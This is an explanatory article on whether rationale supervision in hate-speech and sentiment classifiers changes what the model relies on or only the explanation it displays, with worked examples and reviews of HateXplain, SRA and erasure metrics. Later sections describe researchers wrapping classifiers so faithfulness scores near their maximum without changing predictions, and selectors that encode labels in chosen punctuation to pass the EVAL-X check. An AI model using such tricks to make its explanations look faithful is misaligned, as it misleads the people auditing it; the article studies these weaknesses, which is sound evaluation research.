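# Testing whether rationale supervision changes what a text model relies on or only the explanation it displays

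## What it means for a model to rely on a word

A text classifier assigns a label to a piece of writing, such as "positive" or "negative" to a film review, or "hateful" or "harmless" to a social media post. Developers usually train one on labelled texts, adjusting its parameters until its predictions match the labels. The labels don't specify which words the predictions should depend on. If exclamation marks happen to appear mostly in favourable reviews, a classifier can score well by counting them, and nothing in the labels will correct it. A cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not a valid reason for it is called a shortcut. *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) describes a well-known case in hate-speech detection, where a classifier may flag a harmless comment as toxic because it mentions a group that is often the target of abuse.

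In rationale supervision, annotators mark the words that justify each label, and training penalises the classifier when its own explanation, a list of importance scores for the words, disagrees with the marks. This is meant to make the classifier base its predictions on the marked words. But the penalty acts on the explanation, which people also use to check whether the training worked. The explanation can come to resemble the human marks while the prediction still depends on the same words as before. To distinguish this cosmetic change from a real one, we need a definition of "relying on a word" that does not depend on the explanation.

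### Rationales and the joint objective

Classifiers process text as tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. A rationale is the set of input tokens that a human annotator marks as the reason for the label. Mathew and colleagues credit Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko with introducing the idea in 2007. Early researchers used simpler classifiers than today's neural networks and directly penalized parameter values that disagreed with the marks, according to *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven datasets with human rationales.

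HateXplain is a collection of about 20,000 posts in which two or three annotators highlighted the words that justified the label of each hateful or offensive post. To turn these highlights into a training target, Mathew and colleagues wrote each annotator's highlights as a row of ones and zeros, averaged the rows, and applied a softmax, which converts any list of numbers into positive weights that add up to one. A plain softmax would give a token that everyone marked only about 2.7 times the weight of a token that nobody marked, so they added an adjustable setting, the temperature, to concentrate the weight on the marked tokens. Posts labelled normal have no highlights, and their target gives every token the same weight.

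Other teams settle disagreement between annotators differently. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) keeps a token if at least half of the annotators marked it. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, build one version of the HateXplain rationales from every token that anyone marked and another from only the tokens that everyone marked. Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *ER-TEST*, describe task-level rationales, in which a word list fixed in advance determines which tokens count as important in every text, so no one has to read the texts individually.

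Whatever the source of the marks, the training objective has the same form. In the notation of Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, it is

L(θ) = L_cls(θ) + λ · L_expl(θ)

where θ stands for all the parameters of the classifier. L_cls is the ordinary classification loss, which is high when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. L_expl is the explanation loss: for each training text an explainer computes importance scores from the classifier, and a distance function measures how far those scores lie from the human rationale. The number λ, zero or greater, sets the weight of the explanation loss, and λ = 0 gives back ordinary training. Human rationales enter only during training. At test time the classifier receives the text alone.

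The distance can be the mean squared or mean absolute difference between scores and marks, or a measure from information theory such as cross-entropy or the Kullback–Leibler divergence. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) still uses these losses for hate speech. The order loss, which Joshi and colleagues include in their comparison, is more lenient. It requires only that every marked token score higher than every unmarked one, and it suits rationales with some mistaken marks.

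In all these versions, the parameters affect L_expl only through the explainer's scores. So two classifiers whose explainers give identical scores on the training texts have the same explanation loss, even if they arrive at their predictions in very different ways.

### Three kinds of explainer

An explainer is any method that gives each input token a score for its importance to a prediction. Three kinds recur in this work.

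Most current text classifiers are transformers, stacks of layers in which each position in the text gathers information from the other positions in proportions set by attention weights. Many classifiers put a special token at the start of the text and base the prediction on what that token has gathered by the top layer. Its top-layer attention weights are therefore a natural candidate for an explanation, and they require no extra computation. However, a weight may reflect more than the word it is assigned to. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, study this in recurrent networks, an older design that passes information along the text from one word to the next. By the time attention applies, the internal state at each word already carries information from the whole input, so a weight belongs to the word in its context, not to the word alone. The same holds for the upper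 layers of a transformer.

Gradient-based explainers measure how much the classifier's output would change if the numbers that represent a token changed very slightly. A common version, input-times-gradient, multiplies that rate of change by the token's representation. It needs one backward pass through the network, the same kind of calculation that training uses.

Perturbation-based explainers delete or mask tokens in the text, run the classifier again and record how the output changes. LIME, a widely used example, does this many times for one text, fits a simple model to the results and uses that model's coefficients as importance scores.

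Any explainer can be used for analysis, but the one in the explanation loss has to be differentiable, so that training can follow its gradient, and fast enough to run at every training step. In practice, this favours attention and the simpler gradient methods. The supervised explainer is the one whose scores the explanation loss acted on. An unsupervised explainer is one that is applied only after training. The same method can be supervised in one experiment and unsupervised in another.

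In many systems, the explainer that is supervised also produces the explanation shown to readers. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* trains the attention weights towards the human marks and then presents the most heavily weighted tokens as the reason for each decision, so the displayed explanation comes directly from the weights that the supervision adjusted.

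### Reliance, plausibility and faithfulness

Reliance is how far the prediction changes when someone changes a token or cue in the input. To measure it for a token t in a text x, take the classifier's probability for its predicted label, replace t, run the classifier again and subtract:

reliance on t = p(predicted label | x) − p(predicted label | x with t replaced)

This definition doesn't involve an explainer, but it leaves open what goes in the token's place. Deleting "great" from a review, masking it, replacing it with "some" and replacing it with "terrible" are four different interventions, and each may change a classifier's output by a different amount. Replacing a single token can also understate reliance when other words support the same label. If a comment contains two insults and either would be enough for the label, removing one may hardly change the prediction.

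*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) observes that plausibility is usually measured as agreement with human rationales, the words that annotators highlight. Faithfulness here means agreement with what the prediction depends on, which ties it to reliance.

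An explanation can be faithful but implausible, or plausible but unfaithful. If a classifier counts exclamation marks and its explanation highlights them, the explanation is faithful but implausible. If the explanation highlights "great" instead, it is plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg consider this second case possibly the worst. They give the example of a judge who receives a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and assumes the explanation shows what the model actually relied on.

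They also say that human judgements and human labels should not be used to evaluate faithfulness. Their reason is that people do not know how the model works (if they did, they would need no explanation), so their opinion of an explanation can only measure its plausibility. Rationale supervision already includes human marks in the training objective. If the supervised explainer afterwards agrees well with marks of the same kind, this shows that the training met its objective, but not whether the model relies on the marked words.

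### Scores for agreement and for erasure

The usual score for agreement with rationales is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Tokens that score above a threshold are treated as the machine's rationale. As the threshold falls from the highest score to the lowest, the curve plots the share of human-marked tokens above it against the share of unmarked tokens above it. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen marked token scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one, with ties counting half. For example, suppose an annotator marks "truly" and "great" in "a truly great film !", and the five tokens score 0.05, 0.15, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.30. Five of the six pairs of a marked and an unmarked token are in the right order ("truly" scores below "!"), so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average and a perfect ordering gives 1.

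The order loss is also zero only when the ordering is perfect, ties aside, so a classifier trained to zero order loss has an AUC of 1 by construction, again ignoring ties. DeYoung and colleagues use a related score, the area under the precision–recall curve. Its chance level is the share of tokens that annotators marked, not 0.5, so the two scores are not comparable.

For faithfulness DeYoung and colleagues define two erasure scores. Write r for the rationale tokens and ŷ for the label that the classifier predicts on the full text x:

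comprehensiveness = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x without r)

sufficiency = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | r alone)

Comprehensiveness is the fall in the model's confidence when the rationale is removed, and a high value means that the rationale tokens mattered. Sufficiency is the fall in confidence when only the rationale is kept. A low sufficiency value is good, and zero means that the rationale alone supports the prediction as strongly as the full text does. Either score can be negative. Kamp and colleagues give the example of a film-review snippet whose marked words ("the greatest family-oriented") yield a higher probability of positive sentiment on their own than the whole snippet does, because the other words lower that probability. They suggest reading sufficiency as a measure of how much the context adds, which describes such cases better than the name does.

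Some papers define sufficiency so that higher is better, the reverse of DeYoung and colleagues' convention. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, subtract in the opposite order. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, subtract the fall in confidence from one and count a negative fall as zero, which keeps the score between 0 and 1. A sufficiency of 0 is therefore ideal in DeYoung and colleagues' convention but the worst possible score in Carton and colleagues'.

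Studies also differ in which tokens r contains. DeYoung and colleagues test the model's explanation by erasing the tokens that its own explainer ranks highest. They erase either as many tokens as annotators mark on average in that dataset or a series of fractions from the top 1% to the top 50%, averaging the scores across the series. Carton and colleagues test reliance on the words that people marked by erasing the human rationale. The choice matters a good deal when comparing a model before and after rationale supervision, because supervision changes the explainer's ranking. If the experimenter erases the top-ranked tokens each time, the two scores come from erasing different words, and a difference between them may reflect the new ranking, a change in reliance, or both. Erasing the human rationale both times keeps the erased words the same.

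Both scores also depend on how the classifier behaves on damaged text. Erasing words often leaves text that is ungrammatical and unlike anything in the training data, and Kamp and colleagues warn that classifiers can behave irregularly on such input.

### A worked example: "great !"

As an example, the two-token text "great !" has the label positive and the human rationale "great". Let g be 1 if "great" is present and 0 if not, and define e the same way for "!". The classifier's top layer has two positions, each holding a number called its value. The layer multiplies each value by the attention weight on that position and adds the results to get the logit z. The probability of the positive label is 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), so logits of 0, 1 and 2 give probabilities of 0.500, 0.731 and 0.881.

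Before supervision, the attention weights are (0.5, 0.5) and the values are 2g and 2e, so the logit is 0.5 · 2g + 0.5 · 2e = g + e. This classifier, the baseline, relies equally on the word and the punctuation mark.

Supervision pushes the attention towards (1, 0), all of it on "great", and the classifier can reach these weights in two ways. In the changed model, the values are still 2g and 2e, so the new weights remove the exclamation mark's contribution and the logit becomes 2g. In the cosmetic model, a lower layer has already mixed both cues into the first position, whose value is now g + e. The top layer uses only that position, so the logit is still g + e.

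| | Baseline | Cosmetic model | Changed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-layer attention | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Logit | g + e | g + e | 2g |
| Probability of positive, full text | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| The same, "great" replaced by a neutral token | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.500 |
| The same, "!" replaced by a neutral token | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.881 |
| Comprehensiveness of "great" | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.381 |
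| Sufficiency of "great" | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0 |
| AUC of attention against the rationale | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The cosmetic model resembles the changed model in its attention and attention AUC, but it responds to every intervention on the text like the baseline. Replacing "great" lowers confidence by 0.881 − 0.731 = 0.150 in both the baseline and the cosmetic model, and by 0.881 − 0.500 = 0.381 in the changed model.

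The joint objective cannot distinguish the cosmetic model from the changed one on this text. With mean absolute error as the distance, the explanation loss is 0.5 for the baseline and 0 for the other two, and the classification loss is −ln(0.881), or 0.127, for all three. Raising λ does not help, because it multiplies an explanation loss of zero for both the cosmetic and changed models. More texts of the same sort do not help either, because g equals e wherever the two cues are both present or both absent, so g + e equals 2g. Only a text with exactly one of the two cues can make a difference, through the classification loss, and if exclamation marks help to predict the labels in the training data, minimizing that loss favors continuing to use them. Ferreira and colleagues suspect this kind of rerouting through lower layers in trained sentiment classifiers whose attention moved while the results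 from other explainers barely changed.

Jacovi and Goldberg give a criterion that fits the baseline and the cosmetic model. They derive it from an assumption they find throughout the literature, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Under this assumption, an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for models that make the same decisions. The baseline and the cosmetic model agree on every possible input but have different attention weights, so attention is unfaithful by this criterion. The two networks do work differently inside, and the weights (1, 0) correctly describe which position the top layer draws on. But highlighting the word "great" attributes the weight to the word itself, and at the top layer the first position no longer represents that word alone.

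An unsupervised explainer would have revealed the difference here. The gradient of the logit with respect to g and e is (1, 1) for both the baseline and the cosmetic model, and (2, 0) for the changed model. Gradients describe these logits exactly because the logits are plain sums, but they only approximate a large network locally.

The cosmetic model's comprehensiveness is well above zero because the model has always used "great". A change in reliance would show up as a rise over the baseline, so the supervised classifier's score alone is little evidence of one. Comprehensiveness is also not proportional to a word's share of the logit. "Great" supplies half of the baseline's logit, but removing it lowers the predicted probability by 0.150, well under half of the 0.381 drop from removing both tokens, because the curve from logit to probability flattens towards the top. Carton and colleagues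 partly correct for this by dividing comprehensiveness by the fall in confidence on an empty text. This gives 0.39 for the baseline and the cosmetic model and 1 for the changed model, and it makes classifiers with different levels of confidence easier to compare.

In a real network, nobody can write out the logit to see which cues it contains, so experimenters use four kinds of test. Erasure scores measure how far confidence falls when the rationale tokens are removed, or when only those tokens are kept. Unsupervised explainers show whether importance has shifted beyond the scores that the explanation loss acted on. Counterfactual token edits replace chosen tokens, such as the name of one social group with that of another, and measure the change in the prediction. Contrast sets contain test examples that people have minimally edited, usually to change the correct label, and test whether the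 classifier's prediction changes with it.

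## Erasure scores of hate-speech classifiers trained on human highlights

Mathew and colleagues trained two kinds of classifier on their HateXplain posts, each once on the labels alone and once on the labels and the annotators' highlights. One was BERT, a twelve-layer transformer pretrained on a large body of English text, and the other was a recurrent network with a single attention layer on top. In BERT, the explanation loss compared the highlights with the final-layer attention of the special token at the start of the post. In the recurrent network, it compared them with the attention weights that combine the word states into one summary of the post. A heavy weight on the explanation loss, λ = 100, gave the best classification results, and they used it for both.

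They then computed the two erasure scores by removing the five tokens that an explainer ranked highest, or keeping only those. They chose five because annotators highlight about that many tokens per post on average. The explainers were attention, which the explanation loss had acted on, and LIME, which was not used in training. The table gives each score without supervision and then with it. AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, measures agreement with the highlights.

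| Classifier and explainer | AUPRC | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, attention | 0.778 → 0.626 | 0.447 → 0.424 | 0.057 → 0.160 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.747 → 0.722 | 0.436 → 0.500 | 0.008 → 0.004 |
| Recurrent network, attention | 0.643 → 0.841 | 0.278 → 0.281 | 0.001 → 0.039 |
| Recurrent network, LIME | 0.650 → 0.685 | 0.308 → 0.343 | −0.075 → −0.075 |

The recurrent network's results are close to what one would expect if supervision mostly changed the explanation it displays. After supervision, its attention agrees much better with the highlights, but removing the five most heavily weighted tokens lowers its confidence by almost exactly as much as before. Agreement with the highlights rises by 0.198 for attention but only 0.035 for LIME.

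The BERT results are stranger, because supervising the attention made it agree less with the highlights. Mathew and colleagues report this fall but don't explain it. They also say that raising λ improves plausibility and sufficiency and lowers comprehensiveness, which is hard to reconcile with BERT's attention scores, where plausibility and sufficiency both got worse.

The two BERT rows also show opposite effects of supervision. Comprehensiveness fell by 0.023 when using attention to select the words to erase, but rose by 0.064 when using LIME. Both rows describe the same two classifiers, so the difference can only come from which words were erased.

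### Supervising a single attention head

*Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* applies more direct supervision to the same posts. Each BERT layer has twelve attention heads, each with its own weights. The method, Supervised Rational Attention (SRA), supervises only one of the 144 heads, in the ninth layer. The explanation loss is the mean squared difference between that head's weights and the majority-vote highlights, and it applies only to hateful and offensive posts. The coefficient on this loss, written α instead of λ, is 10 in the main experiments.

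This supervision makes the attention match the highlights more closely. The study measures agreement with IoU F1, which counts an explanation as a match when the tokens it shares with the highlight make up more than half of the tokens in the two combined. IoU F1 rises from 0.019 at α = 0 to 0.537 at α = 10, while the F1 score for classification goes from 0.671 to 0.683. Even α = 0.05 raises IoU F1 to 0.397. Results are similar whichever of the layer's twelve heads is supervised, with scores between 0.528 and 0.551.

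High agreement with so little loss in classification performance could mean that the model now relies on different cues, or that only the explanation it displays has changed. The old cues can still reach the prediction through the network's 143 other heads, and three more layers follow the supervised one.

The abstract claims that SRA's explanations are "more faithful and human-aligned". The evidence for faithfulness is two erasure scores, a comprehensiveness of 0.417 and a sufficiency of −0.013, averaged over five training runs. Compared with figures from earlier work, SRA has better sufficiency than all the other BERT models with attention explanations (0.057 to 0.160) but worse comprehensiveness than all of them, including Mathew and colleagues' unsupervised BERT (0.447). The study reports no erasure scores for its own classifier at α = 0, so it doesn't show whether supervision raised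 or lowered the scores.

The number of erased tokens may also differ between SRA and the older models. SRA's precision on highlighted tokens is 0.937 and its recall is 0.579, so it selects only about three-fifths as many tokens as the annotators did. If the erasure test removed only those tokens, comprehensiveness would tend to be lower for that reason alone.

The Portuguese results give more cause for doubt. On HateBRXplain, a set of 7,000 Instagram comments with highlights, SRA's comprehensiveness is 0.454. LIME and SHAP, which need no access to attention, reach 0.909 and 0.846 on a classifier of the same architecture trained without highlights. Across five runs, SRA's agreement with the human highlights is steady (IoU F1 of 0.716, with a standard deviation of 0.025), but the effect of removing the words it highlights varies a good deal (comprehensiveness has a standard deviation of 0.114).

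The spread also helps interpret the HateXplain table, which gives one figure per model and no measure of chance variation. On the English posts, SRA's comprehensiveness has a standard deviation of 0.019 between runs. If Mathew and colleagues' models varied as much, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.027. The fall of 0.023 under attention is smaller than that. The rise of 0.064 under LIME is a little over twice the standard deviation, so it is probably more than noise, though it rests on one pair of models.

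In one of the study's examples, a post that annotators labelled as hate speech compares refugees to rabid foxes. SRA's attention moves to the words of the metaphor, and the probability of hate speech rises from 7% to 39%, although both models still choose "offensive". Another example is a friendly remark that contains a reclaimed slur. SRA correctly classifies it as normal but places about 99% of the supervised head's attention on the slur, which makes little sense as an explanation of why the remark is harmless. The head seems to have learned to find the kind of word that annotators highlight, regardless of what the classifier predicts.

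### Posts that mention a targeted group

Mathew and colleagues also tested for bias with scores computed only from the model's predictions. Rearranging the attention weights cannot improve these scores unless it also changes some predictions.

They grouped hateful and offensive posts together as toxic and computed three AUCs for each of ten communities. Each AUC is the chance that the classifier gives a random toxic post a higher toxicity score than a random normal one. The subgroup AUC uses only posts that mention the community. The BPSN AUC ("background positive, subgroup negative") compares normal posts that mention the community with toxic posts that do not, and it falls when the classifier treats the mention itself as a sign of abuse. The BNSP AUC compares toxic posts that mention the community with normal posts that do not, and it falls when the classifier misses abuse aimed at the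 community. They combined the results for the ten communities using a power mean with exponent −5, which gives most weight to the worst results. For two communities with AUCs of 0.6 and 0.9, it gives 0.67 instead of the ordinary average of 0.75.

With supervision, BERT's subgroup score rose from 0.762 to 0.807, its BPSN score from 0.709 to 0.745, and its BNSP score from 0.757 to 0.763. Mathew and colleagues conclude that rationales reduce bias on all three measures, and they attribute this to the community terms in the highlights. But the recurrent network's BPSN score, which most directly measures the shortcut of flagging harmless posts that name a group, fell from 0.662 to 0.636.

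SRA did not reproduce the gain. Between α = 0 and α = 100, its subgroup score went from 0.7165 to 0.7157, its BPSN score from 0.7170 to 0.7192 and its BNSP score from 0.8169 to 0.8204. The paper describes its BNSP result as a significant improvement over Mathew and colleagues' supervised BERT, at 0.835 against 0.763, but most of that gap was already there without supervision. SRA's flat scores show that a classifier's attention can move much closer to the highlights while its treatment of these posts stays almost the same. They don't refute the earlier result, because the two studies supervised different parts of the network with different losses.

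Even a solid gain in these AUCs would not show which words the classifier had stopped using, because the test compares different posts without changing any words in them. Swapping one identity word for another in the same post tests this more directly.

### Separating the model from the erased words

The usual before-and-after comparison, which erases each model's own top-ranked tokens, mixes a change of model with a change of erased words. Write C(f, r) for the average comprehensiveness of model f when the experimenter erases the tokens r. Let f₀ and r₀ be the old model and the tokens its explainer selects, and let f₁ and r₁ be the same for the new model. The usual comparison reports C(f₁, r₁) − C(f₀, r₀), which is the sum of two parts:

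C(f₁, r₁) − C(f₀, r₀) = [C(f₁, r₀) − C(f₀, r₀)] + [C(f₁, r₁) − C(f₁, r₀)]

The first bracket changes the model and keeps the erased tokens fixed. The second keeps the model fixed and changes the tokens.

A variation on the "great !" example shows how far the second bracket can mislead. Suppose that the old classifier has the logit 1.5g + 0.5e, so that it relies mainly on "great". Suppose also that its attention weights are 0.25 on "great" and 0.75 on "!", with values of 6g and 2e/3. The logit is then right but the explanation points to the wrong token. Supervision moves all the attention to "great". In the cosmetic model the logit stays at 1.5g + 0.5e, and in the changed model it becomes 2g. Erasing one token at a time gives these values of comprehensiveness:

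| Model | Erase "!" (old explanation) | Erase "great" (new explanation) | Erase "great" (human rationale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.063 | 0.258 | 0.258 |
| New model, cosmetic | 0.063 | 0.258 | 0.258 |
| New model, changed | 0 | 0.381 | 0.381 |

In the cosmetic case, comprehensiveness rises from 0.063 to 0.258 when the experimenter erases each model's own top token, even though the classifier responds to every possible input as it did before. The score rises because the explanation's top token is now the word the classifier relied on all along. A better explanation can be worth having, but it isn't a change in reliance.

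The full grid shows whether the model changed because each column keeps the erased words the same. In the cosmetic case, the two models have identical scores in every column, while in the changed case the score for "great" rises and the score for "!" falls to zero. Comparing scores within columns is safer than dividing the total rise between the model and the tokens, because the shares depend on which is changed first. For the changed model, switching the tokens accounts for 0.381 of the rise if the model is changed first, but only 0.195 if the tokens are switched first.

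In this small example, the new explanation happens to match the human rationale. In real posts they usually differ, and the human column is then the most informative of the three. The experimenter should also erase the same number of tokens each time.

For each explainer, Mathew and colleagues report only two of the six cells, the old model with its own tokens and the new model with its own tokens. Their table does allow one comparison within a single model, the supervised BERT. Erasing the five tokens that attention selects gives a score of 0.424, and erasing the five that LIME selects gives 0.500. This gap of 0.076 comes entirely from the choice of tokens, and it is larger than either difference between the old and new BERT. *Human-Aligned Rationale Learning for Explainable Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), a preprint without peer review, also scores each model on its own tokens. It adds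 an explanation loss to training on HateXplain and measures faithfulness by how much the prediction drops after removing the tokens that the model's explanation selects.

Kamp and colleagues come closest to reporting erasure scores for human rationales. They used the same human rationales to score BERT and Pythia, a small language model, with and without attention supervision. They expected a model that had learned from the rationales to need the rest of the text less, which would move its sufficiency score towards zero. Instead, the supervised models' scores were further from zero, more variable, or both. These scores are averages over many tasks and cover only sufficiency, so they cannot show whether erasing the human rationales hurt the supervised models more. But they provide no evidence that the marked words alone supported the prediction better after supervision.

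### Confidence and normalised scores

Even when the same words are erased, comprehensiveness can rise because the classifier has become more confident. Doubling the logit of the changed model in the earlier example, from 2g to 4g, changes neither its predictions nor its ranking of the tokens, since "great" is still the only word that affects the logit. But the probability of the positive label on the full text rises from 0.881 to 0.982. Without "great" it remains 0.500, so comprehensiveness rises from 0.381 to 0.482.

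Training with an extra loss, or for longer, can easily change a classifier's confidence. A rise of 0.1 in comprehensiveness would be larger than any difference in the HateXplain table.

Carton and colleagues designed their normalised scores to correct for this. The divisor, the fall in confidence on an empty text, is what they call the null difference:

N = max(0, p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | empty text))

Before dividing, they set any negative comprehensiveness to zero. Their normalised sufficiency, rewritten for the convention in which sufficiency is a fall in confidence, is

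normalised sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | r alone)) / N

After normalisation, both scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. For the logits 2g and 4g, the null difference is 0.381 and 0.482 respectively. These values equal the comprehensiveness, so the normalised comprehensiveness is 1 in both cases and the spurious rise disappears. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) adopts both normalised scores.

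The null difference also reflects a classifier's bias towards one label. Carton and colleagues give an example from a dataset of personal attacks on Wikipedia, where annotators highlight nothing in harmless comments. Their classifier predicts "no attack" for an empty text, so an empty rationale appears almost perfectly sufficient for a harmless comment. After normalisation, it is barely more informative than no text. In a fact-checking dataset, removing the rationale affected one label much more than the other, and normalisation evened out the difference. In film reviews, a similar difference remained after normalisation, which suggests that the classifier's default label did not cause it.

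The correction works perfectly for the logit 2g only because that classifier relies on a single word. When a classifier relies on two, doubling the output still distorts the result. Doubling the original baseline's logit from g + e to 2g + 2e lowers the comprehensiveness of "great" from 0.150 to 0.101 and the normalised value from 0.39 to 0.21, even though "great" still supplies half of the logit. The values fall because the exclamation mark alone now keeps the probability at 0.881. Greater confidence can therefore raise or lower comprehensiveness, depending on how the classifier divides its reliance, and normalisation removes only part of the effect. The normalised value also becomes unstable when N is very small, as it is for harmless comments, because a trivial fall in confidence can then equal N.

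A crossed comparison therefore needs each model's null difference alongside its scores. Neither HateXplain nor the SRA study reports the null difference. The two models may also differ in how they handle text with missing words. Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, warn that a rationale will tend to look less sufficient than it is if the classifier wasn't trained on such text.

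### Sufficiency and the surrounding text

If human rationales with good sufficiency scores were the ones that help in training, developers could at least use the score to decide when to try supervision. Kamp and colleagues tested whether this holds on six datasets: argument detection, film-review sentiment, HateXplain, inference between sentences, and two grammatical and name-finding tasks converted into classification. With variants, these made fourteen tasks. They trained BERT, ModernBERT, Pythia and GPT-Neo on each task with three random seeds, and supervised the final layer's attention.

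Supervision improved the average F1 score in only six to eight of the fourteen tasks, depending on the model. BERT gained 14% on arguments about topics absent from its training data. On HateXplain, BERT gained 1% when the rationales included every word that any annotator had marked, and lost 1% when they included only the words that all annotators had marked. ModernBERT started from much lower scores and gained 22% and 14% on the same two versions.

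Sufficiency did not predict these gains. Kamp and colleagues expected larger improvements where sufficiency was close to zero or negative. For BERT, the correlation across datasets had the expected sign (−0.49) but was far from significant with six data points (p = 0.33). For the other models, it was weak or absent.

Within datasets, the pattern was reversed for some models. The supervised BERT was more accurate on texts with the highest sufficiency values, where the rationale was least sufficient on its own, than on texts with the lowest. The accuracy gap between the top and bottom tenths was 62 percentage points on the argument task where supervision had helped most, and 15 points on the HateXplain version where it had not helped.

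Part of this gap is arithmetic. Kamp and colleagues track the probability of the correct label, while DeYoung and colleagues track the probability of the model's predicted label. In a task with two labels, the correct label's probability can fall by more than 0.5 only if it was above 0.5 on the full text, so the prediction was right, and it can rise by more than 0.5 only if the prediction was wrong. Kamp and colleagues observe exactly these two thresholds in the argument data.

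Kamp and colleagues take these results to support their reading of sufficiency as "contextual impact". A high value shows that words outside the rationale raise the classifier's confidence in the label, but those words may be legitimate evidence that the annotators left unmarked or a shortcut that happens to work on the test set. They note that a classifier that succeeds through such shortcuts can have a high value even when the rationale is informative.

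## Raising erasure scores without changing a prediction

Erasure scores test reliance only if a classifier's response to a text with words missing reflects how it handles complete texts. This was true in the "great !" example because the logit depended only on which cues were present, so deleting "great" had the same effect as replacing it with a neutral word. A real network receives "!" and "some !" as different inputs and can respond to them differently. Ordinary training uses only complete texts, so it constrains the response to erased ones indirectly, if at all.

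One more version of the example shows what can go wrong. The patched model has the baseline's logit, g + e, on complete texts. On texts with a word missing, it has the changed model's logit, 2g. The three classifiers give these probabilities of the positive label:

| Input | Baseline | Changed model | Patched model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "great !" | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| "great" (the mark deleted) | 0.731 | 0.881 | 0.881 |
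| "!" (the word deleted) | 0.731 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| "some !" (the word replaced) | 0.731 | 0.500 | 0.731 |

The changed and patched models have the same erasure scores for "great", with a comprehensiveness of 0.381 and a sufficiency of 0. But replacing "great" with "some" lowers the patched model's confidence by only 0.150, the same as in the baseline. On complete texts, the patched model relies on the exclamation mark as much as the baseline does.

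### Near-maximal scores with the same predictions

Hsia and colleagues showed that trained networks can respond very differently to complete and erased texts. They took BERT classifiers for five of the datasets in DeYoung and colleagues' benchmark and used the 10% of tokens that an explainer ranked highest as the rationale. They then wrapped each classifier in a system that preserved its behaviour on complete texts but changed it on erased ones. This is possible because erased texts are easy to recognise. On film reviews, a second BERT model sorted inputs into five categories (complete reviews, and the highlighted or leftover words for each of the two labels) with 85% to 94% accuracy.

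The table gives comprehensiveness for the original and wrapped classifiers. Movies is a set of film reviews, and BoolQ is a set of yes/no questions, each about a passage. Integrated gradients is an explainer that adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the actual text.

| Dataset and source of highlights | Original | Wrapped |
|---|---|---|
| Movies, attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Movies, integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
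| Movies, LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Movies, random words | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| BoolQ, attention | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| BoolQ, integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| BoolQ, LIME | 0.09 | 0.73 |

The F1 score stayed at 92.4 on Movies and 58.4 on BoolQ. On two other datasets it fell by up to 1.5 points, because the system sometimes misclassified a complete text as an erased one.

Random highlights cannot explain a classifier, because they are chosen without using it. Yet on Movies, the wrapped classifier scores 0.65 with random highlights, while the original classifier scores at most 0.38 with a real explainer. The paper prints identical figures for random highlights on Movies and BoolQ, which may be a copying error, but the same thing happened on MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset (0.10 to 0.75), and FEVER, a fact-checking dataset (0.04 to 0.91).

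These scores are close to the limit. If c is the confidence on the full text, comprehensiveness is at most c, when confidence without the rationale is zero. Sufficiency is at least c − 1, when confidence on the rationale alone is one. Comprehensiveness minus sufficiency is therefore at most 1, and the wrapped BoolQ classifier with LIME reached that value to two decimal places. On Movies, nearly all the gain was in comprehensiveness. The original classifier was already 85.8% confident on average on the highlighted words alone, which left little room to improve sufficiency, but it was also 77.7% confident without them, which left much more room to improve comprehensiveness.

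So even a near-maximum comprehensiveness score does not show that a classifier relies on the erased words when it processes complete texts. This does not mean that rationale supervision inflates the score. Hsia and colleagues designed their system to inflate it, whereas the explanation losses in the hate-speech experiments above are computed only on complete posts and reward no particular response to erased ones. Supervision does change parameters that also affect how the model responds to erased text, so the scores may rise or fall.

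### EVAL-X and highlights that encode the label

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, proposed a different score, EVAL-X, for a related problem. Some systems select a few words and then classify the text from those words alone. If the selector and classifier train together, the selector can make the decision itself and pass it to the classifier in code, through its choice of words. Hsia and colleagues describe a selector that picks a full stop when the label is positive and a comma when it is negative. EVAL-X is a separate model, trained to predict the correct label from randomly masked inputs. It has not learned the code, so its accuracy on the selected words should drop sharply.

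Hsia and colleagues found that highlights can encode the label and still pass the EVAL-X check. They picked words from each film review using only the classifier's predicted label and how strongly each word goes with that label in the training data. With ten words per review, EVAL-X was 83.7% accurate, compared with 92.5% for the classifier on full reviews. That difference is within the 10% drop they allowed before calling highlights suspicious. With a hundred words, EVAL-X was 92.4% accurate.

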